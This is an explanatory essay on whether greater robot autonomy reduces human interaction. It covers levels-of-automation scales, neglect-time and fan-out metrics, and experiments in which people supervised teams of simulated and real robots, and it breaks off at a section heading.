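# Does more robot autonomy mean less human interaction? Neglect, collaboration and the supervision of autonomous systems

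## The dispute and the terms it uses

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together and how to design robots for that work. One of its central ideas is autonomy, the extent to which a machine can sense, plan and act towards a goal in a given task and setting without outside control. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, may have plenty of autonomy on one floor of a house but none on the stairs. Since the 1970s engineers have placed machines on scales that run from full human control to full machine control, and a machine's position on the scale is its level of autonomy. Researchers disagree about what a higher level does to the human's share of the work. The answer affects how many people a robot fleet needs, how to train them and what their screens should show.

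A tracked robot that searches a damaged building for survivors can have different amounts of autonomy. In the simplest version, an operator outside drives it with a joystick while watching its camera feed, and can do little else. This is teleoperation, the continuous remote control of a machine by a person. If engineers add navigation, the operator marks rooms on a floor plan, the robot drives from one to the next, and the operator takes over when rubble blocks a door or an image might show a person. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a person sets goals, monitors and steps in while the machine carries out the actions. With more autonomy still, the robot can also choose its own route, map the building and pick out likely survivors, so nobody has to list rooms for it.

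At that level the human no longer steers the robot, but it is harder to say what happens to the rest of the human's work. A medic will want to know how reliable a sighting is. The team leader may want the stairwell searched again because somebody heard knocking there, and two firefighters entering a corridor need to know whether the robot is about to come down it. All of them would have asked the operator of the joystick robot, but with the exploring robot they must get their answers from the machine or from someone who spends time working out what it has been doing.

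In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, a technical report from the Georgia Institute of Technology, Beer, Fisk and Rogers reviewed how researchers had used the idea of autonomy and found many inconsistencies. In a 2014 article, the same three psychologists described two schools of thought. One holds that higher autonomy requires less frequent interaction, and the other that it requires higher levels of interaction, meaning more sophisticated exchange. The first can fairly be called the neglect school because its members reason from neglect time, the expected time a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below a chosen threshold. Members of the second, the collaboration school, reason from interdependence. They argue that more capable robots take on work in which one team member's actions depend on another's.

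The two statements can both be true, because "less frequent" refers to how often people and robots interact, and "higher levels" refers to the content of those interactions. A robot could need its operator once an hour instead of once a minute, but require ten minutes of careful discussion each time. The conflict begins when someone bases a staffing plan on one statement without considering the other.

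The question is still open. For *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, Retzer and Niessen (2026) interviewed 20 employees in hospitality, manufacturing and care, and they treated both accounts as plausible when setting up the study. They write that autonomy shapes the types, frequency and intensity of interaction. In their view, people can leave a more autonomous robot alone for longer, but the intense exchanges that designers propose for social robots, with speech and emotional cues, need a robot autonomous enough to perceive and react to the people around it. The collaboration school claims the reverse of this last point, that autonomy depends on interaction. A robot may need autonomy to hold a conversation, but it doesn't follow that every autonomous robot needs conversation, since a robot vacuum cleaner works without it.

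### Intervention and interaction

Beer and colleagues resolved part of the dispute by distinguishing interaction from intervention. Interaction covers any exchange between person and machine, including instructions, questions, reports and shared work. Intervention is interaction in which a person performs or corrects part of the machine's task. An operator who grabs the joystick to free a robot's jammed track is intervening, while a medic who checks a sighting with the robot is interacting with it but doing none of its searching.

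Greater autonomy should reduce intervention almost by definition, since a more autonomous robot needs a person to do less of its task. This does not imply that the medic will ask more or fewer questions. Beer and colleagues make the related point in the technical report that a robot may supplement a task and also impose new demands on its user. In practice, the boundary between intervention and other interaction is a little unclear. When the team leader sends the robot back to the stairwell, one observer could record a correction to a faulty search and another could record a new goal. Any study that counts interventions has to decide in advance how to classify such cases.

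Research on human-robot interaction usually defines autonomy narrowly, as the absence of a human operator's involvement while the robot runs. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers from four leading venues and found that only 235 stated or implied a definition. Of those, 178 (75.7%) used this one. Another 238 papers used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle".

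The majority definition treats autonomy as the operator's absence. A researcher who adopts it has conceded a good deal to the neglect school before collecting any data, because more autonomy then cannot mean more work for the operator during the run. But the definition covers only operators, so it does not rule out more work for others, such as the medic.

Kim and colleagues propose six forms of autonomy in place of the single scale. Operational autonomy, the sense the majority uses, is the operator's absence during the run. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot pursues a goal, and shared autonomy is the degree to which the robot and operator both pursue one. Non-deterministic autonomy is the degree to which nobody specified the robot's behaviour before the run. Cognitive autonomy covers the robot's reasoning and choosing, and physical autonomy covers its actions, such as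 moving about freely.

Kim and colleagues measure the operator's involvement and the robot's involvement separately, which is useful for this dispute. Many earlier models made the two add up to a fixed total, so that 90% human involvement implied 10% robot involvement. Kim and colleagues point out that a drone swarm typically involves a lot of both, while a robot that wanders at random has neither an operator nor a goal. They suspect that mixed definitions also explain some contradictory findings. One study found that people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another found that they trusted it less, but the first appears to have varied human intervention and the second the robot's cognitive abilities.

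### Four meanings of "amount"

Even with intervention set apart, "the amount of interaction" can mean four different things, and arguments about autonomy slide between them.

The neglect school's claim is about frequency, or how often people and the robot exchange anything. Frequency is hard to measure at low autonomy, because an hour of driving by joystick can be counted as one exchange or several thousand. Duration, the length of each exchange, can rise as frequency falls. An operator who has been watching the robot needs a few seconds to see why it has stopped at a door, but one who returns after half an hour may need minutes to understand where it has been, what it has ruled out and why it has stopped.

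The length of an exchange does not show how demanding it is. In *Supervisory Control Systems*, a chapter for the US National Research Council, Sheridan, Fischhoff and colleagues (1983) wrote that people who supervise chemical plants, nuclear power stations, aircraft and deep-sea robots must take in large quantities of information quickly and draw complex inferences from it to perform well, and that a single decision can carry very large costs. In the damaged building, an operator might spend a minute backing the robot out of a corner and another deciding whether a blurred shape justifies sending in a crew, but the second task is more demanding.

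People also load maps, set search rules and carry out tests before the run, and review the recordings and repair the robot afterwards. An observer who records only the time the robot spends in the building will miss this work.

Total human time can rise even when a robot needs fewer exchanges with a person. If a run has *n* exchanges of average length *d*, with preparation time *P* and follow-up time *F*, the total human time is *P* + *n* × *d* + *F*. Suppose, using invented figures, that the robot working through a list of rooms needs 10 minutes of preparation, 20 one-minute exchanges and 10 minutes of follow-up, for a total of 40 minutes. The exploring robot needs 20 minutes of preparation, 5 four-minute exchanges and 15 minutes of follow-up, for a total of 55 minutes. The exploring robot needs three quarters fewer exchanges and the same 20 minutes of human time during the run, but over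 a third more human time in total. Other figures could reverse this result, but in this example, counting only the exchanges would make the exploring robot appear to save a lot of human time. The formula also leaves out demand.

### Teleoperation and supervisory control

*Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter (Niemeyer, 2016), describes a spectrum of ways to control a robot from a distance. At one end is direct control, in which the user moves the robot without automated help. At the other is supervisory control, in which the user and robot exchange very high-level commands and feedback, and the robot needs substantial intelligence. Much of the range between them is what Kim and colleagues call shared autonomy, which takes two forms. The person and robot may act at the same time, as when a robot arm carries out a grasp while its user sets the direction and speed. Or they may take turns, as when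 someone carries a robot vacuum cleaner from room to room and it cleans each room alone.

An experimental manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1970s shows how moving from direct control to programmed control changed the operator's work. Under direct control, the operator moved a master arm by hand, the remote arm copied the motion, and motors fed the forces back to the operator's hand. The operator could also program the same equipment. To program the arm to take a nut off a bolt, the operator placed its jaws on a nut, pressed a button to record the position, set the grip force, recorded a half turn and specified a short pull. The program then tested whether the nut was free. If the pull met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, and the arm went back and turned it again. This routine took 14 commands, and putting the nut in a box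 took 5 more. The operator could then join the two programs, start them with one button, and take over at any point by pulling on the control stick.

During the run, the operator only had to press a button. The operator still had to think about a stuck nut, but now had to foresee it before the run instead of feeling it. Planning ahead this way is worthwhile for fifty nuts but not for one.

More capable machines can also reduce the preparation needed before a run. Kim and colleagues contrast a robot that needs exact instructions (forward one metre, turn left, forward one metre) with one that needs only a destination and finds its own path. Autonomy may therefore increase or reduce the work before a run, depending on whether it comes from a person's detailed program or from the machine's own ability to plan. In the 1970s, engineers working on undersea machines forecast that computers would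 take over some of the operator's functions and make others more demanding, and that the need for better interaction between person and computer would grow.

### The ten-level scale

The same undersea research produced the ten-level scale of automation that most later writers on autonomy have used or disputed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) set it out in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a tidier version in 2000, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in full in *Automation in Aviation*. A paraphrase of that version follows.

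| Level | The computer's part | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Chooses from the full list |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few options | Chooses from the short list |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Accepts or rejects it |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation after approval | Approves or withholds approval |
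| 6 | Carries out its choice after a limited delay | Can veto during the delay |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it | May never hear of the action |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | None |

The steps reflect how authority is divided between the human and the computer. From level 2 to level 4, the computer influences the choice but the human makes it. At level 5 the computer needs the human's consent to act, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects. From level 7 upwards, the levels differ only in what the human finds out. Shorter scales follow the same principle. Gawron describes a 1995 scale by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris with five steps: no automation, systems that suggest actions, systems that act if the human agrees, systems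 that act unless the human vetoes, and full automation.

A single level of automation rarely describes a whole machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens applied automation separately to four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. The exploring robot might gather images without human involvement but sit at level 4 for the decision to send in a crew, where it recommends a room and a person decides.

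The scale does not measure time, and a higher level can take more of a person's day. Suppose a level 5 robot needs approval before it enters each of 40 rooms. If each approval takes three seconds, the operator spends two minutes on them. A level 7 robot needs no approval but sends a report after every room, and if each report takes 15 seconds to read, the operator spends ten minutes reading. Level 6 can also require more constant attention than level 5. A level 5 robot waits for approval, so its operator can step away, but a level 6 robot proceeds after a five-second delay, so an operator who takes the veto seriously has to keep watching.

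Time and authority are partly related. The top three levels remove every exchange that the lower levels require, so a robot that works well at level 9 should need less attention while it runs than one at level 2. How much less depends on how often it fails, how long a person takes to fix it and how many other people rely on its results. Retzer and Niessen still use the 1978 scale to sort their interviewees' wishes, and it suits their question of how much say workers want to keep. A researcher estimating how many robots one person can supervise needs figures in minutes.

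## Measuring autonomy by how long a robot can be left alone (2001 to 2005)

Between 2001 and 2005, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah worked out how to obtain such figures. They wanted one person to run several robots at once, so they needed to know how long that person could leave a robot alone before it stopped being useful. Most of the neglect school's vocabulary comes from their papers.

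### The neglect curve

The idea came from work on communication delay. *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy* (Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues, 2001) describes work on an interface that let one person control two small wheeled robots from a laptop. Engineers controlling distant robots must allow for communication delay, which Goodrich and colleagues put at around 45 minutes for Mars, 5 seconds for the Moon and half a second between their own laptop and robot. A robot on Mars must manage alone until the next instruction arrives, and so must a robot down the corridor whose operator has turned to another robot. They described turning away as a voluntary delay. Designers could therefore use methods meant for long delays when they expected a robot to get little attention, and methods meant for short delays when they expected it to get a lot.

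They drew this relation as a graph, the neglect curve. The horizontal axis is neglect, roughly the time since the operator last attended to the robot, and the vertical axis is the robot's effectiveness. The curve for a joystick robot starts high and drops almost vertically, because the robot does nothing useful once the operator lets go. The curve for a fully autonomous robot is flat but lower. The curves for robots that follow waypoints, places the operator marks on a map for the robot to visit, lie between these two. Their effectiveness holds up for a while and drops when the waypoints run out. The 2001 curves were hypotheses, because the group had not yet measured any.

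The flat line was low because the group's robots, in fully autonomous mode, could only wander about and map their surroundings. They could do this for a long time, but they accepted no human input, so nobody could send them anywhere. Goodrich and colleagues drew from such cases the rule of thumb that as a robot's level of autonomy rises, the range of tasks it can handle shrinks. They also expressed this rule by saying that tolerance of neglect falls as efficiency rises.

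The two versions differ slightly. A robot vacuum cleaner can run for an hour without attention but does only one job, which fits the version about breadth. It may still clean a floor as well as a remote-controlled machine, in which case its owner gives up no efficiency on that job.

Better design can also improve both quantities at once. Goodrich and colleagues said that designers should try to move the "knee" of the curve, where effectiveness begins to drop steeply, as far to the right as possible. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) describes a small test in which this seems to have happened. Four people used a joystick to drive a robot around the top floor of a university building while answering two-digit sums. They did this once with ordinary joystick control and once with the robot using its sonar to adjust the steering and avoid obstacles. They spent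 an average of 57% of their time on the sums with the assisted version, compared with 38% with the ordinary joystick. They also drove better with assistance, reaching 85% of the best possible performance on the course, compared with 63% without it.

All four people improved on both measures, although one gained only a percentage point of free time. Results from four people on one course are weak evidence for the size of the effect, but they are enough to show that the rule of thumb describes a choice between the control modes available at a given time, and that an engineer can sometimes avoid that choice.

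### From the curve to the number of robots

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich turned the curve into a set of formulas. They wanted robots that would help a person accomplish more with limited attention, and had little interest in robots that needed nobody.

Their example is a robot in a field of rocks and trees. It accepts a compass direction, drives until it meets an obstacle, then stops and waits. On any single leg, its effectiveness is constant and then drops to zero. The legs differ in length, so its average effectiveness over many legs declines smoothly with time. Once a designer has chosen an effectiveness threshold, they can read the neglect time off this curve.

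Neglect time stays the same in a larger field with the same density of obstacles, but it shortens if the obstacles are denser or the performance threshold is stricter. It therefore describes a robot in one setting and at one standard of performance, and is not a fixed property of the machine.

The other quantity in the formulas is the effort a person spends getting the robot going again. Olsen and Goodrich called it interaction effort because most of it is thinking, which timing a person's mouse use would not capture. They divided it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as commands. The group's later work uses interaction time, the expected time a person needs to bring a neglected robot back to good performance. The formulas are easier to follow when this quantity is in seconds.

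Suppose an operator leaves a robot alone for its neglect time, *NT*, then spends the interaction time, *IT*, on it, and keeps repeating this. Each cycle lasts *NT* + *IT*, and the robot takes up *IT* of it. The robot's attention demand is its share of the operator's time:

attention demand = *IT* / (*IT* + *NT*)

The rest of the cycle is free time:

free time = 1 − attention demand = *NT* / (*IT* + *NT*)

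If each robot takes a quarter of a person's time, the person can manage four. Fan-out, the estimated number of similar, independent robots one person can manage, is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = 1 / attention demand = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

In the last form, *NT* / *IT* is the number of other robots the operator has time to help while one robot runs alone, and the 1 is the original robot. For a joystick robot, *NT* is close to zero, so attention demand is close to 1 and the operator can manage only one robot. The robots are "independent" in the strict sense that no robot's performance depends on another's and no robot can do another's job. The formula also assumes that the operator reaches every robot on time, which is harder to arrange in practice.

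### Two robots compared

A longer neglect time does not guarantee a lower attention demand. The figures for the two robots below are invented.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 60 seconds | 180 seconds |
| Interaction time | 20 seconds | 90 seconds |
| Length of one cycle | 80 seconds | 270 seconds |
| Interactions per hour | 45 | about 13 |
| Attention demand | 0.25 | 0.33 |
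| Free time | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fan-out | 4 | 3 |

An operator can leave Robot B alone for three times as long as Robot A, and has to deal with it less than a third as often. But each interaction with Robot B takes four and a half times as long, so it uses 20 minutes of the operator's time per hour, compared with 15 for Robot A. A manager who replaced a fleet of A robots with B robots to reduce the number of operators would need more operators than before.

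Under the formula, attention demand falls only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than interaction time. Robot B would have matched Robot A's attention demand with an interaction time of 60 seconds, and any shorter time would have made its demand lower than Robot A's.

Both schools are right about neglect tolerance (*NT*) and interaction time (*IT*), and the ratio of *NT* to *IT* determines whose claim matters more for staffing. Olsen and Goodrich use neglect tolerance as their basic measure of a robot's autonomy, so by their definition a more autonomous robot tolerates more neglect. How interaction time changes with autonomy is an open question that requires measurement.

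Two years later, the same group gave a test of whether one person can manage robots of different kinds. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the operator to interact with all the others. One Robot A and one Robot B fail this test, even though together they demand only 58% of the operator's time. Whenever the operator spends 90 seconds on Robot B, Robot A passes its 60-second limit and falls below the acceptable standard. The operator could avoid this by interrupting the work with Robot B halfway through, but would then have to work out where they had left off.

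### Other scales that set autonomy against human work

Other researchers also defined autonomy so that it rose as the human's share of the work fell. In a 2004 classification of human-robot systems, Holly Yanco and Jill Drury measured autonomy as the percentage of time that a robot carries out its task on its own, and intervention as the percentage of time that a person has to control it. The two add up to 100%.

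If every interaction in the table counts as control, Robot A is 75% autonomous on this scale and Robot B is 67% autonomous. Neglect time ranks Robot B higher because it leaves out the length of each intervention, which Yanco and Drury's percentage includes. Their two percentages always add up to 100 because they divide one stretch of time into two parts, so the sum is not evidence that capable robots need less interaction.

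A US government working group took a broader view. In July 2003, military and civilian agencies met at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to agree on definitions of autonomy for unmanned vehicles, partly because the Army needed them for a new weapons programme. Huang, Messina and Albus report on the meeting in *Autonomy Level Specification for Intelligent Autonomous Vehicles*. They include a diagram, which not everyone there accepted, with three axes for a vehicle's autonomy: the difficulty of its environment, the difficulty of its mission and the inverse of its operator's workload. A vehicle therefore scores higher on the third axis when its operator has less to do.

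The other two axes stop a simple machine from scoring well merely because people can ignore it. The participants agreed that a washing machine should not count as highly autonomous, although its neglect time of an hour is longer than that of most robots in this section.

Huang and coauthors are less firmly in the neglect school than their diagram implies. Yanco and Drury made human and robot involvement fractions that add up to one, but Huang's report records a suggestion that they should not be. According to this preliminary view, which is much like the collaboration school's, interaction becomes more abstract at higher levels of control and, with good design, might greatly enhance what the system can do. The Army said at the meeting that it did not foresee any system without human-robot interaction.

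The participants also considered two practical measures, vehicles per operator and person-hours per flight hour. Fan-out estimates the first. The second could also include preparation and repair, so it comes closer to total human time. Later versions of the group's framework kept the three-part structure but changed some of the names. *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) calls the human axis "human independence" and replaces "levels of autonomy" with "contextual autonomous capability" as the central concept.

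### Measuring the curves with students and simulated robots

The Brigham Young group still had to test whether real people and robots produced curves of the predicted shape. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) set out to measure, for each way of controlling a robot, how performance declines while the operator is busy elsewhere and how it recovers after the operator returns. Performance may keep falling at first after the operator returns, because the operator needs a moment to see what the robot is doing. A careful operator therefore has to come back before performance falls to the threshold.

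Crandall and colleagues treated a robot's autonomy and its interface as a single package, because both affect these curves. A robot with good software but a confusing screen can take a long time to correct. They compared three packages, and the robot avoided obstacles by itself in all of them.

| Scheme | What the operator does | Test sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Teleop | Steers with a joystick | 15 |
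| P2P (point-to-point) | Tells the robot what to do at the next junction, such as "turn left" | 48 |
| Scripted | Places a series of markers on a map for the robot to follow | 57 |

The robots were simulated and had to reach goals in mazes. At each moment the researchers compared the robot's progress along the shortest route with the progress it would have made at top speed. At full speed, scores ranged from 1 for a robot heading for its goal to −1 for one heading directly away. The researchers also estimated the complexity of each maze on a scale from 0 to 1, using the number of junctions and the amount of clutter.

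Forty computer science and engineering students who had never driven the robots took part. Each completed three ten-minute sessions and used two of the three schemes. Participants worked with a robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button to leave it. The computer then locked them out for a random time, between 10 and 60 seconds for Scripted and between 5 and 30 seconds for P2P. For Teleop, the lockout was always 10 seconds. During the lockout, participants controlled a second robot or did two-digit addition and subtraction.

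The method depended on these secondary tasks because people with nothing else to do would have watched the robot, and the researchers would have learned little about how it performed unattended. The sums also occupied the participants' memory, so they returned to the robot as a busy operator would, with some catching up to do. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, a fuller account of the same experiment, Crandall and Goodrich add that the computer ended each turn with a Teleop robot after ten seconds. Participants had little reason to leave a robot that would stop making progress as soon as they left.

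The declines matched the hypothesis. In mazes with a complexity of 0.35, a Scripted robot was still working at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while Teleop and P2P robots had reached zero or nearly so. Teleop robots, which were driven by joystick, recovered fastest. They reached their best performance within a few seconds, and the other two types took about ten seconds longer. Scripted robots peaked at a lower level than the others.

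Crandall and colleagues then worked out how much attention each scheme needed to keep a robot's average performance at about 0.30. Teleop needed almost constant attention, and P2P needed much more than Scripted. At most levels of complexity, the Scripted robots needed shorter and less frequent interactions than the P2P robots. Greater autonomy therefore improved both parts of the ratio, unlike in the case of Robot B.

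This is good evidence for the neglect school on one kind of job. Driving through a maze has a clear goal and a measure of progress at every moment, and the operator never has to judge what the robot has found. Nobody else in the experiment relied on the robot or asked it anything. We can infer little from these results about a search team, where much of the human work may lie in those exchanges.

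Even in the simulator, P2P robots performed better than Scripted ones in the easiest mazes for which Crandall and Goodrich plotted the trade-off, those with a complexity of 0.20, but they took more of the operator's time. An employer who cared more about speed than staffing might have preferred them.

### The test with a real robot

The lead shrank further outside the simulator. Crandall and colleagues put a wheeled robot with a camera, a laser rangefinder and sonar in a condemned building, and added boxes to make the rooms cluttered and more maze-like. Eight college students who had already driven the robot with a similar interface tried P2P and Scripted, and played Tetris when they were not attending to the robot. There were two courses, one simple and one more complex.

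P2P now reached higher performance than Scripted, though its performance declined much faster when the student turned away. Scripted still needed less of the operator's time, so a designer would have to choose between better performance and a lighter workload. In most of the simulated mazes, Scripted had been the better choice overall.

Crandall and colleagues trace most of the change to localization, the robot's estimate of where it is. The simulated robot had its correct position, but the real robot's estimate was often slightly wrong, so a marker on the operator's map did not always match the right place in the building. This error has less effect on an instruction to turn left at the next junction, because the robot can detect the junction with its own sensors.

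The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate it. The students in the building had experience, unlike those in the simulator, the secondary tasks differed, and eight people is a small group. Still, the result is a reason for caution about staffing estimates from simulations. The more autonomous scheme depended on a component that worked perfectly in the simulator, and when that component became unreliable, the difference between the schemes changed in nature as well as in size.

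### Problems the researchers found with their own measures

Brigham Young researchers Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge that neglect time is an imperfect measure, because a designer can raise it just by slowing the robot down. A slow robot takes longer to reach the next place where it needs help.

Suppose Robot A travels at half a metre per second and covers 30 metres during its 60 seconds alone, then stops while the operator gives it new instructions. At half the speed, it takes 120 seconds to cover the same 30 metres. Its neglect time doubles, its attention demand falls from 0.25 to 0.14 and its fan-out rises from 4 to 7. But the operator can still give only one instruction every 20 seconds, and each instruction still produces 30 metres of travel, so seven slow robots cover 5.4 kilometres in an hour, the same as four fast ones.

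Whether slowness is a fault depends on the job. Olsen and Goodrich note that moving slowly might be a very effective choice if the robot's task were to study the rocks and trees on the way. A fan-out figure is of little use without a measure of how much work the whole team gets done.

Trust also affects the measurement. Researchers can estimate neglect time without a user by placing a robot at random, giving it a goal and timing how long it makes progress. They can also watch people at work and time how long it takes after each instruction for the user to give another, or for the robot's performance to fall too low. When Olsen and Goodrich's group looked at actual use, they found that people who trusted a robot less stepped in sooner. If a nervous operator returned to Robot A after 30 seconds instead of 60, its attention demand would rise from 0.25 to 0.4 and its fan-out would fall from 4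 to 2.5, with no change in the robot.

An operator who intervenes early may be right to do so. A robot may be getting closer to its target while driving into a dead end, and a person who can see the map will redirect it before its measured performance drops. A short gap between instructions can therefore reflect either distrust or good judgement. Crandall and colleagues' main experiment measured how long the robots could manage alone, but real operators might not leave them for that long. It could not show how often distrust or good judgement leads to early intervention, because the computer decided when participants could return.

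A third problem is that neglect time and interaction time are not independent. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that is given a description of the world and the desired behaviour in formal logic, then reasons out what to do. It might work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take so much effort that its attention demand would rise. They also warn that more sophisticated robots can be harder to plan for, because communication becomes more complicated and people may expect the wrong things of the robot or find its behaviour too hard to predict.

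The Scripted robots showed a weaker form of this link. Participants kept working with a robot after it reached peak performance, presumably because placing more markers gave it more to do alone and so increased its neglect time. A designer who assumes that interaction time will stay fixed as autonomy increases will overestimate how many robots one person can manage.

The formulas also leave out work done by engineers. Olsen and Goodrich note that a fairly autonomous robot may need a great deal of reprogramming and redesign, which they count as interaction. In a footnote to his thesis, Crandall says that for this reason no robot is completely autonomous. Attention demand includes only interaction while the robot is running, so fan-out is useful for deciding how many operators a shift needs, but an estimate of the service's total cost based on it can be far too low.

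Finally, interaction effort may rise with the number of robots. An operator with several robots has to decide which one needs help, then recall its surroundings and, if the robots differ, its abilities. Olsen and Goodrich thought the effort of regaining this context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots became. If managing four A robots raised the interaction time for each from 20 seconds to 30, the same formula would give a fan-out of 3, so an estimate based on one robot would be too high.

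## Testing the prediction with several robots at once (2004 to 2008)

The fan-out formula uses measurements of a person working with one robot to predict how well that person will manage a team of robots. Groups at Brigham Young University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pittsburgh tested it by putting people in charge of teams of simulated robots. The predictions were usually too optimistic, although in one experiment the teams did better than predicted.

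### Eighteen robots in a maze

For *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood gave each player 18 robots and a maze with 10 hidden targets. The player dragged a marker to show each robot where to go, and a race ended when the robots had touched every target. The map stayed dark wherever no robot had been, so most of the work was searching.

The robots came in three types, all with the same controls. A "simple" robot drove straight towards its marker and stopped at the first obstacle. A "bounce" robot slid off obstacles as long as it could still get closer to the marker, but dead ends trapped it. A "plan" robot could see obstacles within a set radius and worked out a path around them, so only large dead ends stopped it.

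Olsen and Wood first hoped to find a plateau, the team size beyond which extra robots stop improving the result, but gave up because this would have taken many runs at every plausible team size. Instead they gave people more robots than anyone could use and measured how many were moving on average. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, later credited them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but Olsen and Wood never measured one. Their paper contains only a sketch of what a plateau would look like.

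This count can differ by one from the fan-out in the earlier formula. Four A robots (60 seconds of neglect time, 20 of interaction time) fill an operator's day, but if each robot stands still while the operator instructs it, only three are moving at any moment. Olsen and Wood allowed for this by using activity time, the time a robot keeps making progress after a command:

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

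A car keeps moving while its driver steers, so its activity time is *NT* + *IT* and the two formulas agree. If a robot stops while it receives instructions, its activity time is *NT*, and the formula that uses activity time gives a result one lower than the other.

The first players were students paid for their time, and some of them made little effort. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to races for cash prizes, in which eight people competed in one room. Each person ran eight races in mazes where obstacles filled 35% of the space. Another competition used mazes where obstacles filled 22%.

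| Robot type | Robots moving, 35% obstacles | Robots moving, 22% obstacles | Interaction effort, 35% | Interaction effort, 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.84 | 3.06 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.77 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 5.11 | 9.09 | 2.88 | 2.69 |

Players kept three to five times as many plan robots moving as simple ones. The last two columns show Olsen and Wood's test of the formula. They could not time interactions directly, so they measured interaction effort as activity time divided by fan-out. Since all the robots had the same controls, a correct formula should give the same interaction effort for each type. Within each competition, the differences in interaction effort between types were not statistically significant.

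That test is less demanding than it looks. The average number of moving robots is roughly the number of commands times the average activity time, divided by the length of the race. Dividing activity time by that average gives the length of the race over the number of commands, which is the average gap between commands. So the races showed that players gave commands at about the same pace whatever robots they had, and that smarter robots worked longer after each command. This supports the neglect school, since the smarter robots in this maze did not need longer instructions. But nobody measured interaction time separately, so the races do not show that anyone could have predicted the number of moving robots in advance.

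### Where the simple equation failed

Olsen and Wood then ran the 35% mazes on a smaller display, so that players had to scroll. Interaction effort rose, as expected with a worse interface, but by 46% for simple robots and only about 25% for the other two types. The formula does not account for that difference. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that players with simple robots were barely keeping one of them going (the average was 1.12) and spent nearly all their time entering commands, while players with the better robots spent more of their time planning. Interaction time includes several activities, and their proportions change with the size of the team.

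A competition at different speeds also suggested this. Bounce robots had a fan-out of 4.44 at the slowest setting and 1.62 at the fastest, which was five times as fast. Interaction effort was 3.51 for the slow robots and 2.53 for the fast ones. Olsen and Wood took the higher figure for slow robots as evidence that watching more robots, and switching between them, adds to the effort of each interaction.

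The same figures support Olsen and Goodrich's warning about slow robots. Assuming that robots travelled at their set speed whenever they were moving, the slow fleet covered about 13 units of distance in the time the fast fleet covered 24.

Fan-out also depends on having enough work for all the robots. In early trials the robots all started in one corner and got in each other's way, so fan-out was low. Olsen and Wood then spread them around the edge of the maze, which they admitted was less realistic for a search. Even then, the number of moving robots fell towards the end of a run as players found the targets. Olsen and Wood called this task saturation. A low measured fan-out may therefore reflect a small job, and an employer who buys as many robots as an operator can handle may not have work for all of them.

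### Predicting teams of three

The team experiment by Crandall and colleagues in 2005 was a stricter test, because they made the predictions from one group of people and checked them on another. It also allowed for teams of unlike robots. The feasibility test that ruled out pairing Robot A with Robot B can be written for a team of any size:

*NT* of each robot ≥ the sum of the other robots' *IT*

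Robot C has a neglect time of 90 seconds and an interaction time of 35 seconds (invented figures again). In a team of two A robots and one C, each A robot may have to wait 20 + 35 = 55 seconds, which is within its limit of 60. C may have to wait 40 seconds, which is within its limit of 90, so the team is feasible. If C's interactions took 45 seconds, each A robot might have to wait 65 seconds and the team would fail the test, even though the A robots were unchanged and C could still wait long enough.

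A team that is infeasible at one performance threshold may be feasible at a lower one, because lowering the threshold usually lengthens neglect time. Crandall and colleagues therefore searched for the thresholds that gave the highest total performance while keeping the team feasible. They calculated this total by adding the robots' individual averages, which assumes that no robot affects another.

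Thirteen people supplied the single-robot measurements, each in six five-minute sessions, using two control schemes. In the point-to-point scheme (P), taken from the earlier maze study, the operator tells the robot what to do at the next junction. In the region-of-interest scheme (R), the operator indicates an area, and the robot plans its own route there and explores. Crandall and colleagues predicted how long each possible team of three robots (PPP, PPR, PRR or RRR) would take to collect nine goals in mazes of three levels of complexity. Another 24 people then managed the teams, producing between 9 and 15 results for each combination of team and complexity.

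In the simplest mazes, the predicted and actual times were close. In complex ones, the teams with the least autonomy, PPP and PPR, finished much sooner than predicted. Their operators had far too much to do, and coped by posting robots in different parts of the maze and ignoring each one until a goal appeared nearby. Crandall and colleagues compared this to a zone defence in sport.

This worked because any robot could collect any goal. The formula assumes that no robot can do another's job, so it counted an ignored robot as a loss even though the operator had found a way to manage without it for a while. Even in the cases it got wrong, the model had predicted that two robots would do as well as three, a sign that the operator was overloaded.

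The prediction also ranked the teams almost correctly. That may be the more useful result, since a designer choosing between PPR and PRR needs to know which is better more than how long each will take. With so few runs per combination, the close match in simple mazes is only moderate evidence that the predicted times are reliable.

### When two robots need help at once

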